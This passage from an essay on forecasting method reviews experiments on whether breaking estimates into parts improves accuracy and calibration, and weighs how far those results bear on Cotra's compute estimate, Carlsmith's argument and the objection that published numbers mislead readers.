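Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and hurt with three of the four small ones. For the large quantities, the median improvement was about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one error factor from the other instead of dividing them. For the small quantities, splitting typically made the error about one and a half times as large. MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed earlier experiments, in which splitting helped with all nine of the large,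 uncertain quantities.

An error in Armstrong's own work shows why breaking a number down can help. A 1975 paper reported that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards in a contest. The true figure was 66.5 million, but other researchers cited the misprint without questioning it. Anyone who had divided 66.5 billion by the world's population would have found about 16 cards for every person alive.

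Breaking an estimate into parts works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors are not all in the same direction. The immigration question did not meet the first condition. The typical participant was wrong by a factor of about two on one of the parts, the US population. Participants also disagreed as much about each part as about the total.

Splitting the estimate into parts should help with Cotra's compute requirement, because it has more than 30 digits. But one part, the horizon length, ranged from a second to decades and was hardly easier to estimate than the whole. The experiment's participants also knew their formula was correct, whereas Cotra's critics dispute hers. The experiment is less relevant to Carlsmith's argument, because its participants estimated quantities, not the probabilities of a series of events with common causes.

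Splitting an estimate into parts didn't make people more confident. Those who split expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but only 9% were. Those who guessed outright expected 39%, but only 11% were. So the author of a detailed model isn't necessarily more overconfident than someone who guesses, though both may be far too confident.

### Whose judgement improves?

The laundering objection is mostly about gullible readers, but the best evidence on whether numbers mislead readers is mixed. A meaningless equation impressed some readers, percentages made others more careful, and early dates for AI did not sway most readers. The evidence that authors can go wrong is at least as strong, since weaker forecasters made more extreme judgements when they had to give a percentage.

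A reader can't tell from "5%" alone whether the forecaster can distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance. The forecaster's record on short-term questions would give some indication. Publishing the model behind the number lets readers check the reasoning, but none of these experiments tested whether readers who can see a model's inputs judge its output any better.
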